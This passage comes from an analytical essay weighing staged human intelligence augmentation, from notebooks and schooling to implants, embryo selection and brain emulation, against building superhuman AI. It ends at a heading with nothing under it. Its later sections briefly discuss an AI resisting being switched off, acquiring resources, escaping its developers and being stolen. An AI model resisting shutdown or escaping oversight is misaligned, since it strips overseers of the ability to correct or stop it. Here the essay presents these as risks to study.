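A connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not exactly how strong or fast each synapse is. It also misses most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond. In living flies, for example, a type of neuron called Usnea helps start feeding, but it had no role in Shiu and colleagues' model. They suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model didn't include. When they disrupted neuropeptide production in these neurons, the flies behaved as if the neurons had been silenced.

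The most serious gap is learning. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds within a second, but synapses also grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and appear and disappear over days. Benson-Tilsen, whose doubts about simulated brain tissue came from these slow changes, says that nobody knows much about processes that take longer than about five seconds. Most existing models keep the connections fixed. The memo estimates that a human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no lasting memories, so a copy of a mathematician might be unable to build on an idea from an hour before.

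Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could also add up. Suppose a synapse grows 1 per cent stronger each time the neurons on both sides fire together. After 100 such firings it is 2.7 times as strong, but if the model wrongly uses 2 per cent, it is 7.2 times as strong. Real brains have mechanisms that limit such growth, and an emulation would need to copy those too.

Researchers can't observe the rules directly in a brain, because the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine different ones after different lengths of time. The memo puts the cost of a million such measurements at about $100 million and that of 100 million at $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. The rules are probably similar from one person to another, so most of this work might need doing only once.

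Work on the roundworm suggests that a wiring diagram may not be enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had the worm's diagram for forty years, yet a leading model of the whole animal can reproduce basic movements but cannot learn.

### Does emulation belong on the staged path?

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that emulation might be "a radical new form of human enhancement". Many of the steps towards it are useful. Neuroscientists already rely on the fly maps, for example. But these steps don't make anyone better at thinking, as each improvement to a notebook or a computer does. That benefit would come only when a human emulation worked. Even then, the scan would have destroyed the original brain, so the person would benefit only if the copy counts as the same person, a question Sandberg and Bostrom left to philosophers.

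The main argument for including emulation is that it starts from a human mind with human values. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes emulating people and then making the copies more intelligent, for example by adding neurons. Developers would not have to work out how to give an artificial mind acceptable goals, because the copy would already have a person's. The essay acknowledges that this helps only if emulation arrives before AI that matches human abilities, which one commenter and the memo both doubt.

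Benson-Tilsen considers emulation harder and riskier than other ways of making people more intelligent. Genetic changes and implants modify a human brain that already works, while emulation has to create a working mind from scratch. If an implant fails, the patient can usually still rely on the rest of their brain, but an emulation has no biological brain to rely on.

He also doubts that the values would survive. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people want, and they vary more in their biology than the cortex does, so they would be harder to model accurately. Researchers would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the copy seem to work, which is very different from how a child acquires values. Bostrom likewise expected the technology to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before a faithful copy.

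Some medical evidence supports this worry. According to the memo, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas drugs that make small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and personality. An emulation might therefore talk sensibly but have different desires from those of the person it was copied from. A conversation with friends and family would be a poor test of whether the copying had worked, and making the copy more intelligent would change it further.

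The other objection is that partial success could speed up AI. Developers could borrow the brain's methods without copying any particular person, and then build systems far larger than a skull could hold. Bostrom thought this would probably happen before anyone produced even a crude emulation. He disliked the prospect because developers could succeed this way without fully understanding what they had built.

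According to the memo, the danger is small, and spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by an estimated one day or so. This is a rough guess, but AI has advanced enormously since 2014 with little help from brain maps. The risk could grow as emulation improves, because the knowledge emulation most needs, how neurons learn over hours and days, may also be the most useful to AI developers.

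## What the cases share, and whether small gains lead to large ones

The table below compares the nine kinds of augmentation on the five questions of size, generality, permanence, speed of improvement and access.

| Case | Size of the gain | How general | Without the aid | How fast people can improve it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and notebooks | Cuts the digits to remember in one multiplication from 18 to 3 | Anything people can write down | Lost, and people remember less of what they trusted to a list | Slowly for paper, quickly for software | Almost anyone who can read |
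| Schooling | About 2 IQ points per extra year near the leaving age | Many abilities, probably not *g* | Seems to last for decades | Slowly | Compulsory in many countries |
| Search engines | Right answers to health questions rose from 70 to 83 per cent | Most factual questions | People learn less than from the same text given directly | Quickly | Anyone online |
| AI assistants | 2.5 times the pull requests, 1.3 times the software releases | Many kinds of work, unevenly | Exam scores fell 0.2 SD after practice with a plain assistant | New models every few months | Anyone online, though heavy use is expensive |
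| Drugs and brain stimulation | 0.1 to 0.2 SD on short tests for the best-studied drugs | A few abilities | Drugs wear off within a day | Slowly | Mostly patients and trial volunteers |
| Implants for movement and speech | From about 6 to 56 words per minute for one man | Movement and speech | Lost | Quickly for software, slowly for electrodes | Mostly trial participants |
| Implants for thinking | 15 to 37 per cent better memory in some patients, nothing shown in healthy people | Memory tasks | Unknown | Slowly | Patients in experiments |
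| Embryo selection and editing | About 5 IQ points predicted from ten embryos | Probably fairly general | Should last for life | About 20 years to check a result | IVF patients who can pay |
| Whole brain emulation | None yet | Unknown | Depends on whether the copy is the same person | Brain maps get cheaper quickly | Nobody |

Tools outside the head spread fast and help with a wide range of work, but they leave people's unaided abilities much the same or a little weaker. Changes to the person are slow and, so far, small or unproven. One reason is that a change to a brain can't always be undone, whereas a company can withdraw a bad version of an AI assistant.

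Schooling is a partial exception, since it changes people and has reached nearly everyone in rich countries. But it takes up years of each child's life, and the measured gain from an extra year of school is modest. Implants for paralysed people are a different kind of exception, because they work like tools.

Small gains would matter much more if each one made the next easier. In one sense this is true, because nobody could have designed a brain implant without writing, schools and computers. But recommending the staged path requires a stronger claim, that making people slightly more capable now brings large gains sooner than working on those gains directly.

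### Bootstrapping

Engelbart made the stronger claim in 1962. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use the extra ability to pursue the next ones, a strategy he called bootstrapping. He would start with computer programmers, because they often work alone on realistic problems and their results are fairly easy to judge by whether the program works. His laboratory would also need programmers, and if better tools made them more effective, they could build the next tools faster.

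Suppose each new tool makes a team 10 per cent faster at everything, including building the next tool. After ten tools the team works 2.6 times as fast. But if each tool adds only half as much as the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the team never gets beyond about 1.2 times its original speed. So small gains from building and using new tools lead to large ones only if each tool keeps adding about as much as the last.

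Engelbart's team built a computer system called NLS and used it for their own work. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes how one tool helped to make the next. The team first designed the system's commands by drawing charts of each step. They then invented a language for describing commands and wrote a program that turned the descriptions into working software. Because the descriptions were ordinary text, programmers could edit them in NLS, and could often change a command just by editing its description.

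By 1970 most of the staff used NLS every day. *Advanced Intellect-Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, 1970) gives the example of a programmer who adds a command for swapping two pieces of text. The programmer opens an index of the system's code, jumps to the existing command for moving text, copies it, changes a few names and tests the result.

This shows that the loop existed, but not that it sped up. The team measured some of the parts and found that the mouse was better than a light pen or a joystick for pointing at text. But Engelbart conceded that most of their assessment of the whole system still had "a very intuitive character", partly because keeping the service running took so much effort. The researchers were also their own subjects, so there was no similar team working without NLS to compare them with.

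The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, says that perhaps no laboratory before or since has produced as much breakthrough innovation as Engelbart's, and it credits bootstrapping. The laboratory's record is impressive, but Donald Wallace, who worked there, described his colleagues as "the best people in the industry at that time", and such a group might have done nearly as well with ordinary tools.

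Engelbart next tried to bring in outside users. In 1967 he volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping its users would adopt NLS. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, explain why this failed. Many of the users wanted a library, and simpler email programs met their other needs. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote that the centre often had to see its users' needs in terms of NLS, and that its priorities came second to the laboratory's. Several leading staff had already left for Xerox. The government's research agency ended its funding in 1974, and the institute sold the project in 1977.

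Bootstrapping was one cause, and the staff's bitter disagreements about Engelbart's leadership were another. Bootstrapping has an inherent weakness, because people who design tools for themselves get very good at serving people like themselves but may learn little about what others need. Many of the laboratory's ideas eventually reached the public through other companies, which redesigned them for beginners.

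Few groups have tried bootstrapping since. In *Bootstrapping Research & Dynamicland*, Victor (2019) calls it an "almost-extinct tradition" that his group is continuing. *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought*, an essay by a collaborator of Michael Nielsen, argues that developers of such tools do not yet form a field in which projects build on one another. Nielsen and Andy Matuschak have written that computers have been disappointing compared with language and writing. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Bernstein replies that this is the wrong standard and that even Engelbart never claimed so much.

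Programmers now have much stronger tools than NLS, but on GitHub, AI has increased the number of releases far less than the amount of code. A bootstrapping laboratory would probably face the same limit, since its progress also depends on experiments, money and willing users.

Tools have helped people develop later stages of augmentation, as AI has with brain maps and speech implants. There is no comparable evidence that stimulants or brain stimulation helped anyone invent a better method, and children selected as embryos for predicted IQ are still too young to do research.

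### The case for skipping weak methods

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that people who want large gains in intelligence should mostly work on those directly. He calls a method weak if it adds less than 1 SD of intelligence and strong if it adds more than 2.5, and admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary. His argument covers changes to the person, not tools such as search engines.

He says most weak methods make people more alert or focused, or reduce their need for sleep, without raising general intelligence at all. Such changes are unlikely to help anyone grasp a much more complicated idea. He thinks the hard part is finding out which changes do raise general intelligence, and that anyone who knew that could probably develop a strong method. His main example is embryo selection, where the evidence that choosing among ten embryos adds a few IQ points is also evidence that repeated selection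 could add many more.

He also doubts that weak methods add up. Raising the dose of a stimulant helps only up to a point, and then does harm. Methods that work in different ways might combine better, such as an implant and a drug that helps people learn to use it, but someone has to develop both. Many other methods only repair a deficit, and the same repair can't help twice. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of removing lead from drinking water.

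Small gains are hard to measure too. They may take months to appear and differ from person to person, and researchers can easily confuse them with the effects of practice. A simple trial needs about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 SD. Four in each group would be enough for a gain of 3 SD. Researchers who try many weak methods in small trials will therefore miss most of the real effects and report some that don't exist.

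People may not adopt a weak method even if it works. Sleeping well is free and improves thinking, yet Benson-Tilsen notes that a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly. He expects that wearing a device for 40 minutes a day would be about as inconvenient as going to bed on time.

Finally, he thinks weak methods seldom lead to strong ones. If increasing blood flow to the brain helped slightly, nobody would expect further increases to keep helping. Equipment that stimulates large areas of the brain also reveals little about what more precise equipment could do.

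This argument risks being circular, because if any weak method that could grow into a strong one counts as strong research, the remaining weak methods cannot do so by definition. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his idea of a weak method is muddled and that some of his arguments may be tautologies. His claim is more useful when applied to particular methods, and it fits the evidence on stimulants well. But the strong alternatives are unproven, and in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he labels his summary a "table of made-up numbers".

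Benson-Tilsen answers the bootstrapping argument with an example. Suppose five researchers are working on a strong method. If one stops to make the others more capable, the remaining four must each become 25 per cent more productive to make up the loss. He doubts that urging four colleagues to take piracetam, a supposed memory drug, would achieve this. With sixteen researchers, the other fifteen would each need to gain only about 7 per cent, and he thinks the attempt might then be worthwhile.

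This is a good argument against diverting a small team to work on drugs with weak effects, but a poor one against using better tools. Companies are already building AI assistants, so no researcher has to leave the project to build them. A team could follow Engelbart in using whatever makes it faster and still follow Benson-Tilsen in choosing what to work on.

### Counting people above 160

Weak methods can have a large effect if enough people use them. In Benson-Tilsen's example, a method adds 0.5 SD, or 7.5 IQ points, and a random 10 per cent of the population uses it. Users who would have scored 152.5 now score 160. About 1 person in 4,300 scores at least 152.5, compared with 1 in 31,600 for 160, so people at or above 160 become about seven times as common among users:

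31,600 ÷ 4,300 ≈ 7.3

The other 90 per cent of the population is unchanged, so the overall increase is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.3 ≈ 1.6

He compares this with a method that adds 3 SD but reaches only 1 per cent of people. It raises a score of 115 to 160. About one person in six would score at least 115 without it, so about one user in six scores at least 160. Scores that high become about 5,000 times as common among users and about 50 times as common overall. The next table shows both examples for a country of 100 million people.

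| Method | Users | People with an IQ of 160 or more | Average gain per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Weak (+0.5 SD) | 10 million | 5,200 | 0.75 points |
| Strong (+3 SD) | 1 million | 162,000 | 0.45 points |

The strong method produces far more people with very high scores, but the weak one adds more IQ points in total. Which is better depends on who produces the benefits. Benson-Tilsen believes that someone who goes from 130 to 160 can do much more good than someone who goes from 100 to 130, but he marks the claim as needing a citation. If he is right, the strong method is much better. If society gains more from millions of people making fewer mistakes at work, the weak method might be better.

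The example also assumes that the weak method works equally well for people who already score very high. Stimulants and memory stimulation seem to help people who are doing badly more than those who are doing well. A method that helped only people below the average would not change how many people score above 160. Embryo selection comes closest to the example. If its predicted gain of five points held at the top of the range, scores above 160 would be about four times as common among the selected children.

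Benson-Tilsen says he knows more about genetic methods than about the others and did not research the article thoroughly. He also allows that general intelligence may depend on many parts of the brain, so treatments that each improve one part slightly could add up after all. He suspects that a determined, well-organised search would find something, and says that one new weak method that clearly worked and could spread would nearly refute his case.

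He adds that a weak method could attract money and researchers to stronger ones, and that if it were easy to spread, spreading it might be the top priority. He also sees a disadvantage in the genetic methods he favours, which is that people enhanced as embryos couldn't do research for decades. With a treatment for adults, the early gains could go to the researchers themselves, as Engelbart wanted.

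### What medicine pays for

Much of the money for the later stages comes from people who want to treat or prevent illness. Companies develop brain implants for people who are paralysed. Benson-Tilsen thinks embryo selection has spread mainly because parents want to avoid disease, and points out that researchers are transplanting stem cells into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease.

He asks how far medicine will go by itself toward developing what enhancement needs. If it develops nearly everything, people who want enhancement have little to add. If it stops slightly short, some extra money could make a real difference. If it stops far short, the gap may be too difficult to close.

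Clinics already produced embryos and read their DNA to test for disease, so companies mainly had to add another score to rank embryos by IQ. Making hundreds of edits to one embryo is a much larger step from preventing disease, because avoiding a single-gene disease may require changing only one gene.

Implants are somewhere in between. Medical funding pays for safer surgery, longer-lasting electrodes and better decoders, all of which an enhancement device would need. But treating paralysis gives nobody a reason to link the brain areas used for reasoning. Investors may pay for some of that work, as they have at Merge Labs.

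Money for a related purpose can divert a project from its original goal, as happened at Engelbart's laboratory. The sponsor needed a dependable information service for its network, while the researchers wanted a system they could keep changing. An implant company could face a similar conflict, since patients need a device that works every day and regulators have to approve important changes to it.

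### Unequal access

Bootstrapping requires unequal access at first, because it gives the best tools to the people who develop them. This inequality is easier to accept if the tools soon become cheap, as computers did, than if the early users can keep their advantage.

Even when everyone has the same tool, some people gain much more than others. In experiments, notes and AI assistants narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers. But at the software company where developers had to double their output, the heaviest AI users gained far more than the rest.

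Embryo selection could produce more lasting inequality, because it is expensive and the scores predict less accurately for people of some ancestries. The gains could also accumulate in families. If two people each owe five IQ points to selection, their children should in theory inherit about the same advantage on average, and the couple could add to it by selecting among their own embryos. By contrast, educated parents can pay for tutors and help with homework, but each child still has to learn to read from the beginning.

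Schooling became widely available because governments paid for it and made it compulsory. They could pay for embryo selection too, which would remove much of the advantage rich parents have in getting it. But officials would then have to decide which traits parents could use public money to select for, and critics who remember the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century have good reason to fear giving officials that power.

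## Staged augmentation compared with building artificial minds

Schools, notebooks, implants and embryo editing all build on the human mind, while the companies developing the most powerful AI start from a machine. Some of these companies hope to reach superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The two routes share some steps, since an AI model that helps mathematicians is also a step towards one that can do mathematics without them. The order matters because much more capable people, if they came first, might build superintelligence more safely or decide not to build it. If superintelligence comes first, it may determine what happens to human augmentation, and some people fear it would cause human extinction.

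### Twenty-four months of AI progress

Researchers usually measure the pace of AI by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

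Neuralink's new trial, LINK, will reportedly follow each participant for 24 months, according to AiSeek. If AI kept up its pace for that long, the growth in task length would be:

2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

A time horizon of 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work. Other kinds of augmentation involve longer waits.

| Wait | Months | Growth in AI task length at the current pace |
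|---|---|---|
| Following one LINK participant | 24 | About 100 times |
| Ten rounds of repeated embryo selection | 60 | About 100,000 times |
| A child growing up | 240 | About 10²⁰ times |

The task in the last row would take a person far longer than the age of the universe, so the trend must break at some point in the next twenty years. But just two or three more years of it would make AI far more capable before the next generation of implants reaches patients. LINK also tests only whether people with ALS can control a computer, not whether an implant improves thinking.

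The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and it never changed by more than 10 per cent. The time horizons were less certain, because they would change by more than a factor of two if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. The two end points also suggest slightly slower growth. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling every 4.2 months, which would give a fiftyfold rise over the LINK follow-up period instead of a hundredfold one.

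However, a hundredfold rise in task length does not mean a hundredfold rise in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

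The tasks also favour AI because a computer can check the answers automatically, and developers can train models on such problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that needed more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and staff at METR, the group behind the time horizons, considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Deciding whether to build a superintelligence is much more like these two tasks than like fixing a program.

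Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures from inside two AI companies. If models have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the task lengths projected from METR's data are 33 times those that OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would close a gap of 33 times in only a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, though that is only a few months of data. Critics have also suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

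Anthropic's own figures are mostly secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outsiders unusual access, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The main conclusions remained. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found AI advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that the assessment attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research and found no bottleneck ahead.

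This is Engelbart's bootstrapping with machines in place of programmers, and it raises the same question of whether each step adds as much as the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. Better models do more research work, the extra work speeds up research, and faster research produces better models. The second stage may be the weak point, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and models can't produce those just by thinking. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against a severe shortage of computers so far, but thinks one could appear later.

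*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is less cautious. Its authors all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI in 2027 that a company would rather have than its whole human research staff. Three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of acceleration as fast as the assessment implied was less than 4 per cent. Their forecasts changed so much in three months that they could change back. But no serious forecast predicts large gains in human intelligence by 2027, so AI would still come before augmentation even if these predictions were wrong by ten years.

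### How far each route could go

Human brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Computer chips take billions of steps a second and exchange signals at a large fraction of the speed of light. These raw speeds exaggerate the difference, because a neuron does more each time it fires than a chip does in one step. But a company can also add computing power by putting up another building, whereas a human brain has to fit inside a skull and, at birth, through a pelvis.

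Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives this as one reason to expect machines to go further than any enhanced person. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, also lists how easily people can copy a digital mind, edit it and expand its memory. Copying may be the biggest advantage. Raising and training a mathematician takes about 25 years, and a second one takes another 25, but once a company has trained a model that can do mathematics, it needs only another computer to run a second copy.

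Some researchers doubted that machines would become superintelligent. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who suggested in 2015 that intelligence might reach a limit because hard problems become exponentially harder as they grow. That could explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI. Such a limit is still possible, but it would also apply to enhanced people, and a company could still run a million copies of a machine that had reached it.

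Machines can almost certainly become more intelligent than augmented people. That matters less than it seems, because few supporters of augmentation expect people to keep up with machines indefinitely. In The Conversation, Bostrom ruled out their doing so "however far enhanced" the human brain might be. In his view, the purpose of augmentation is to have wiser people in charge when the machines are built.

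### Human motives and trained ones

A child from a selected embryo would grow up with a human body and emotions, and with parents and friends, while developers have to give an AI system its motives by training it. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In Brundage's example, an agent as intelligent as Einstein could logically want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom added that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The grass counter would have reason to stop people from switching it off, to acquire resources and to become more intelligent, because each of these would help it count.

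Goals that sound kind can be dangerous too. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined a machine that keeps people "safe and happy" by sealing them in concrete coffins with a supply of heroin. That mistake now seems unlikely, because today's models have learned from human writing what people mean by "happy". But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to instill the right goals in an AI that outperforms human researchers.

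Human motives don't guarantee good behaviour, as dictators have shown. But people have long experience of restraining one another with laws, elections and prisons. They also sleep, age and die, and can't make copies of themselves. These limits keep people's potential abilities below those of machines, but they would also make an enhanced person easier to stop.

### What people could undo

Mistakes in augmentation mostly happen slowly and affect a few people at a time. A patient can switch off an implant, although removing it takes surgery. If the first thousand children born through a new method of genetic selection were unwell, doctors could stop using it, but those children would live with the harm and might pass on their genes.

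A company can withdraw an AI model as long as it controls every copy and the model doesn't resist. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If that happened, the company would achieve little by switching off its own copies.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, calls AI that matches or exceeds people in general a "one-shot" problem, because he believes a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is existential risk, here mainly the risk that AI causes human extinction.) Many developers answer that they get more than one try, because they release a series of models and correct the faults of each. How reassuring this is depends on whether the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If a model is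 too weak to escape from its developers, they can't observe what it would do if it were able to.

### Bostrom's case for enhancing people first

In 2014 Bostrom called enhancing people first "perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence". He meant genetic engineering, along with better institutions to make people collectively wiser. He accepted that smarter people would advance computer science faster and so bring superintelligence sooner, but he thought this was worthwhile because more competent people would oversee its arrival.

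Suppose superintelligence is 40 years away and a reliable way of controlling it is 50 years away. Enhanced people might speed up research on both equally, or speed up one more than the other.

| Effect of enhancement | Superintelligence arrives in | Control method arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 50 years |
| Both kinds of research 1.5 times as fast | 27 years | 33 years |
| AI 1.5 times as fast, control twice as fast | 27 years | 25 years |

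If enhancement speeds up AI development and work on controlling AI equally, the machine still arrives before the means to control it. The dangerous gap between them shrinks from ten years to about seven, but people also have less time for everything else, such as writing laws. Bostrom's plan works only if extra intelligence helps more with control than with building AI, or if it makes people more willing to wait.

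When he wrote, there also seemed to be plenty of time to carry out the plan. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050, and said he had no strong opinion himself. In the meantime, he advised, some of the best mathematicians of his own generation should start work on the control problem. This part of the plan, which did not depend on enhancement, has held up better than the rest.

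### Halting AI and making people more intelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not want human augmentation to have to race AI development. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, and called for an international agreement to stop its development. Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky sees amplification as one way out, perhaps the main one, once development has stopped. Very intelligent people would use the time to work out how to build AI that does what people want.

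Benson-Tilsen admits that he supports amplification partly because Yudkowsky does, but his independent arguments are more useful. The one most relevant to Bostrom's race is that good outcomes are harder to reach than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but helping the patient takes knowledge of where to cut and what to do next. He thinks that building a beneficial AI likewise takes much more understanding than building a destructive one. Extra intelligence would therefore help people who want to make AI safe more than people who want only to make it powerful, because the first group may have to get it right in theory first, while the second can try things and see what works.

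Amplification might also reduce the demand for AI. Many people want advanced AI because it could cure diseases and make everyone richer. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of exceptionally able people were already doing that, the risk of building advanced AI would be harder to justify. Demand might then fall among the public and some scientists, but this seems less likely among companies that hope to make money from AI or governments that fear another country will get it first.

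He also expects more intelligent researchers to take the danger more seriously. He compares the danger to that of a needle just used on a patient with HIV. The virus is invisible and abstract, but people who understand infection are immediately afraid when the needle comes near them. He thinks people who understood AI that well would stop building it, and that many obviously brilliant critics would make those who continued less confident.

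The history so far is discouraging. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three continued building AI. They evidently understood the argument, but each may have believed that a rival would otherwise build it first, and a higher IQ wouldn't remove that incentive.

### Whether more intelligent people would be safer

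Benson-Tilsen also makes a shorter argument using the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose people's bias towards the way things are. He thinks the risk from AI would not fall if everyone became less intelligent. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were the best possible one for avoiding the risk. So greater intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

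He says this isn't really a proof, and the first answer is open to doubt. AI companies recruit from the most able people in the world. If there were far fewer such people, AI would probably advance more slowly, and ordinary politics might have time to catch up. Like Bostrom's race, the test doesn't settle which kind of work would speed up most.

In a second essay, Benson-Tilsen looked for the best reasons to think amplification would raise the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, but some worry him. The most troubling one is about AI research that depends on new ideas instead of enormous computers. Extra intelligence should speed up this research more than almost any other work, and the research attracts people who like technical puzzles they can pursue alone. It is also the hardest kind to regulate, because someone working on a theory at home is harder for inspectors to find than a large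 data centre, which they can identify by its size and electricity use.

This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's plan. A treaty could close the data centres, but the amplified people who grew up under it might then discover how to build AI without them. Their intelligence would help regulation less, because passing a law depends more on persuading many people than on having a brilliant idea. The plan therefore needs most of the amplified people to support the halt, and a few who don't could undo it.

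Another worry is that a high IQ is not the same as wisdom. Scientists can select for IQ because they can measure it, but nobody has a good test of judgement. Millions of people already have IQs above 145, and very few of them work on preventing a disaster with AI. Benson-Tilsen replies that this kind of competence requires both high intelligence and other rare traits, and that people with those traits would achieve more if they were more intelligent.

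Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in 10,000 has the other traits, and that they are unrelated to IQ. About one in 31,600 has an IQ of at least 160, so only about 26 people in the world would have both. If amplification made such IQs fifty times as common, about 1,300 people would have both. But people with the intelligence and without the judgement would also become fifty times as common, so they would still outnumber those with both by 10,000 to one.

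Amplification might change people's values too. An adult whose intelligence rose sharply could lose interest in old friends and commitments, and a treatment that raised intelligence by altering the brain could also alter personality directly. Children's values might be affected by their circumstances. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some very able children become so isolated or unhappy at school that they are drawn to projects like AI, which promise to change the world without anyone's permission. He hopes amplified children would have more company. He calls this speculative, and there is no evidence for it either way.

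A more familiar concern is that if only a small group could become much more intelligent, it might escape everyone else's control. Benson-Tilsen proposes making amplification available to all, so that the majority also becomes better at restraining people who behave dangerously. He thinks restricting it to morally good people would be impractical and wrong. But universal access would take decades, and the first users would have an advantage until then. Universal access would also give the same abilities to people who want to build AI as fast as possible.

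These arguments leave it uncertain whether amplification would raise or lower the risk. The case for amplification is strongest if AI development has really stopped, the halt is enforceable, and many people get access at once. Without a halt, if only a small number of people were amplified, many of them would probably work for AI companies, as many able people do now.

### Merging with the machines

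Elon Musk and the inventor Ray Kurzweil want people to pursue both routes. Musk hopes a fast brain implant will keep people from falling behind AI. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that AI would reach human level by 2029, and that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect people to computers in the 2030s. He expects this to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

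Merging with AI would avoid a contest between people and machines if it worked. But the connection has to exist before the AI becomes dangerous, and by Kurzweil's own dates the AI arrives first. People also may not need a faster connection, given how slowly they make decisions.

If a computer did 99.9999 per cent of a merged mind's thinking, as a millionfold increase implies, the person's motives would govern the whole only if the computer reliably served them. Ensuring that it did is the same problem as building a safe AI, so merging doesn't remove the need to solve it. And if the human part mainly slowed decisions, as happened when chess programs overtook their human partners, the owners of merged minds would be under pressure to let the computer decide.

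### AI first, then better brains

Others would build AI first and use it to find ways to improve people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If so, a few years of work on AI might do more for embryo selection and brain implants than decades of direct work on them. Supporters of speed add that people will also die because of delay, and that someone who dies of cancer the year before a cure arrives has lost as much as anyone killed by a machine.

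Some steps in augmentation would be hard to speed up. AI might design a better genetic edit in an afternoon, but the child would still take twenty years to grow up, and doctors would still have to monitor patients for months after an operation. Very good simulations could shorten these delays, though regulators would have to trust them.

The larger difficulty is that the plan uses AI before anyone has the wiser people who were supposed to make AI safe. The plan is good if the risk is low, as its supporters often openly assume, but if the risk is high, it gives up the main benefit of enhancing people first. A compromise would be to use AI that is strong in biology but too limited to be dangerous in general. This would again require some kind of halt, with developers stopping at that point.

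### Whether there is time

Benson-Tilsen estimates that, with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists might develop a strong genetic method within five to ten years. The first children would then need another twenty years to become researchers, which would be in the 2050s. He thinks there is a substantial chance that superintelligence will take at least that long to arrive, because he considers confident predictions that it is imminent unjustified. He also wants a pause in AI development. Implants or drugs for adults could be faster in theory, but he sees none that seem likely to work.

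He also argues that earlier is better even if success is unlikely. If superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year of the 2050s, producing the first amplified researchers a year sooner would add about two percentage points to the chance that they arrive before it. This justifies funding some of the work, but not relying on it. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right, those researchers would have no decisions left to make unless there were a halt lasting decades.

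Such a halt would have to last through changes of government and wars, even as AI becomes easier to build with ordinary computers. The staged path depends on a halt far more than the reverse. Lifland and colleagues, for example, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, for reasons unrelated to augmentation.

### Who pays for it

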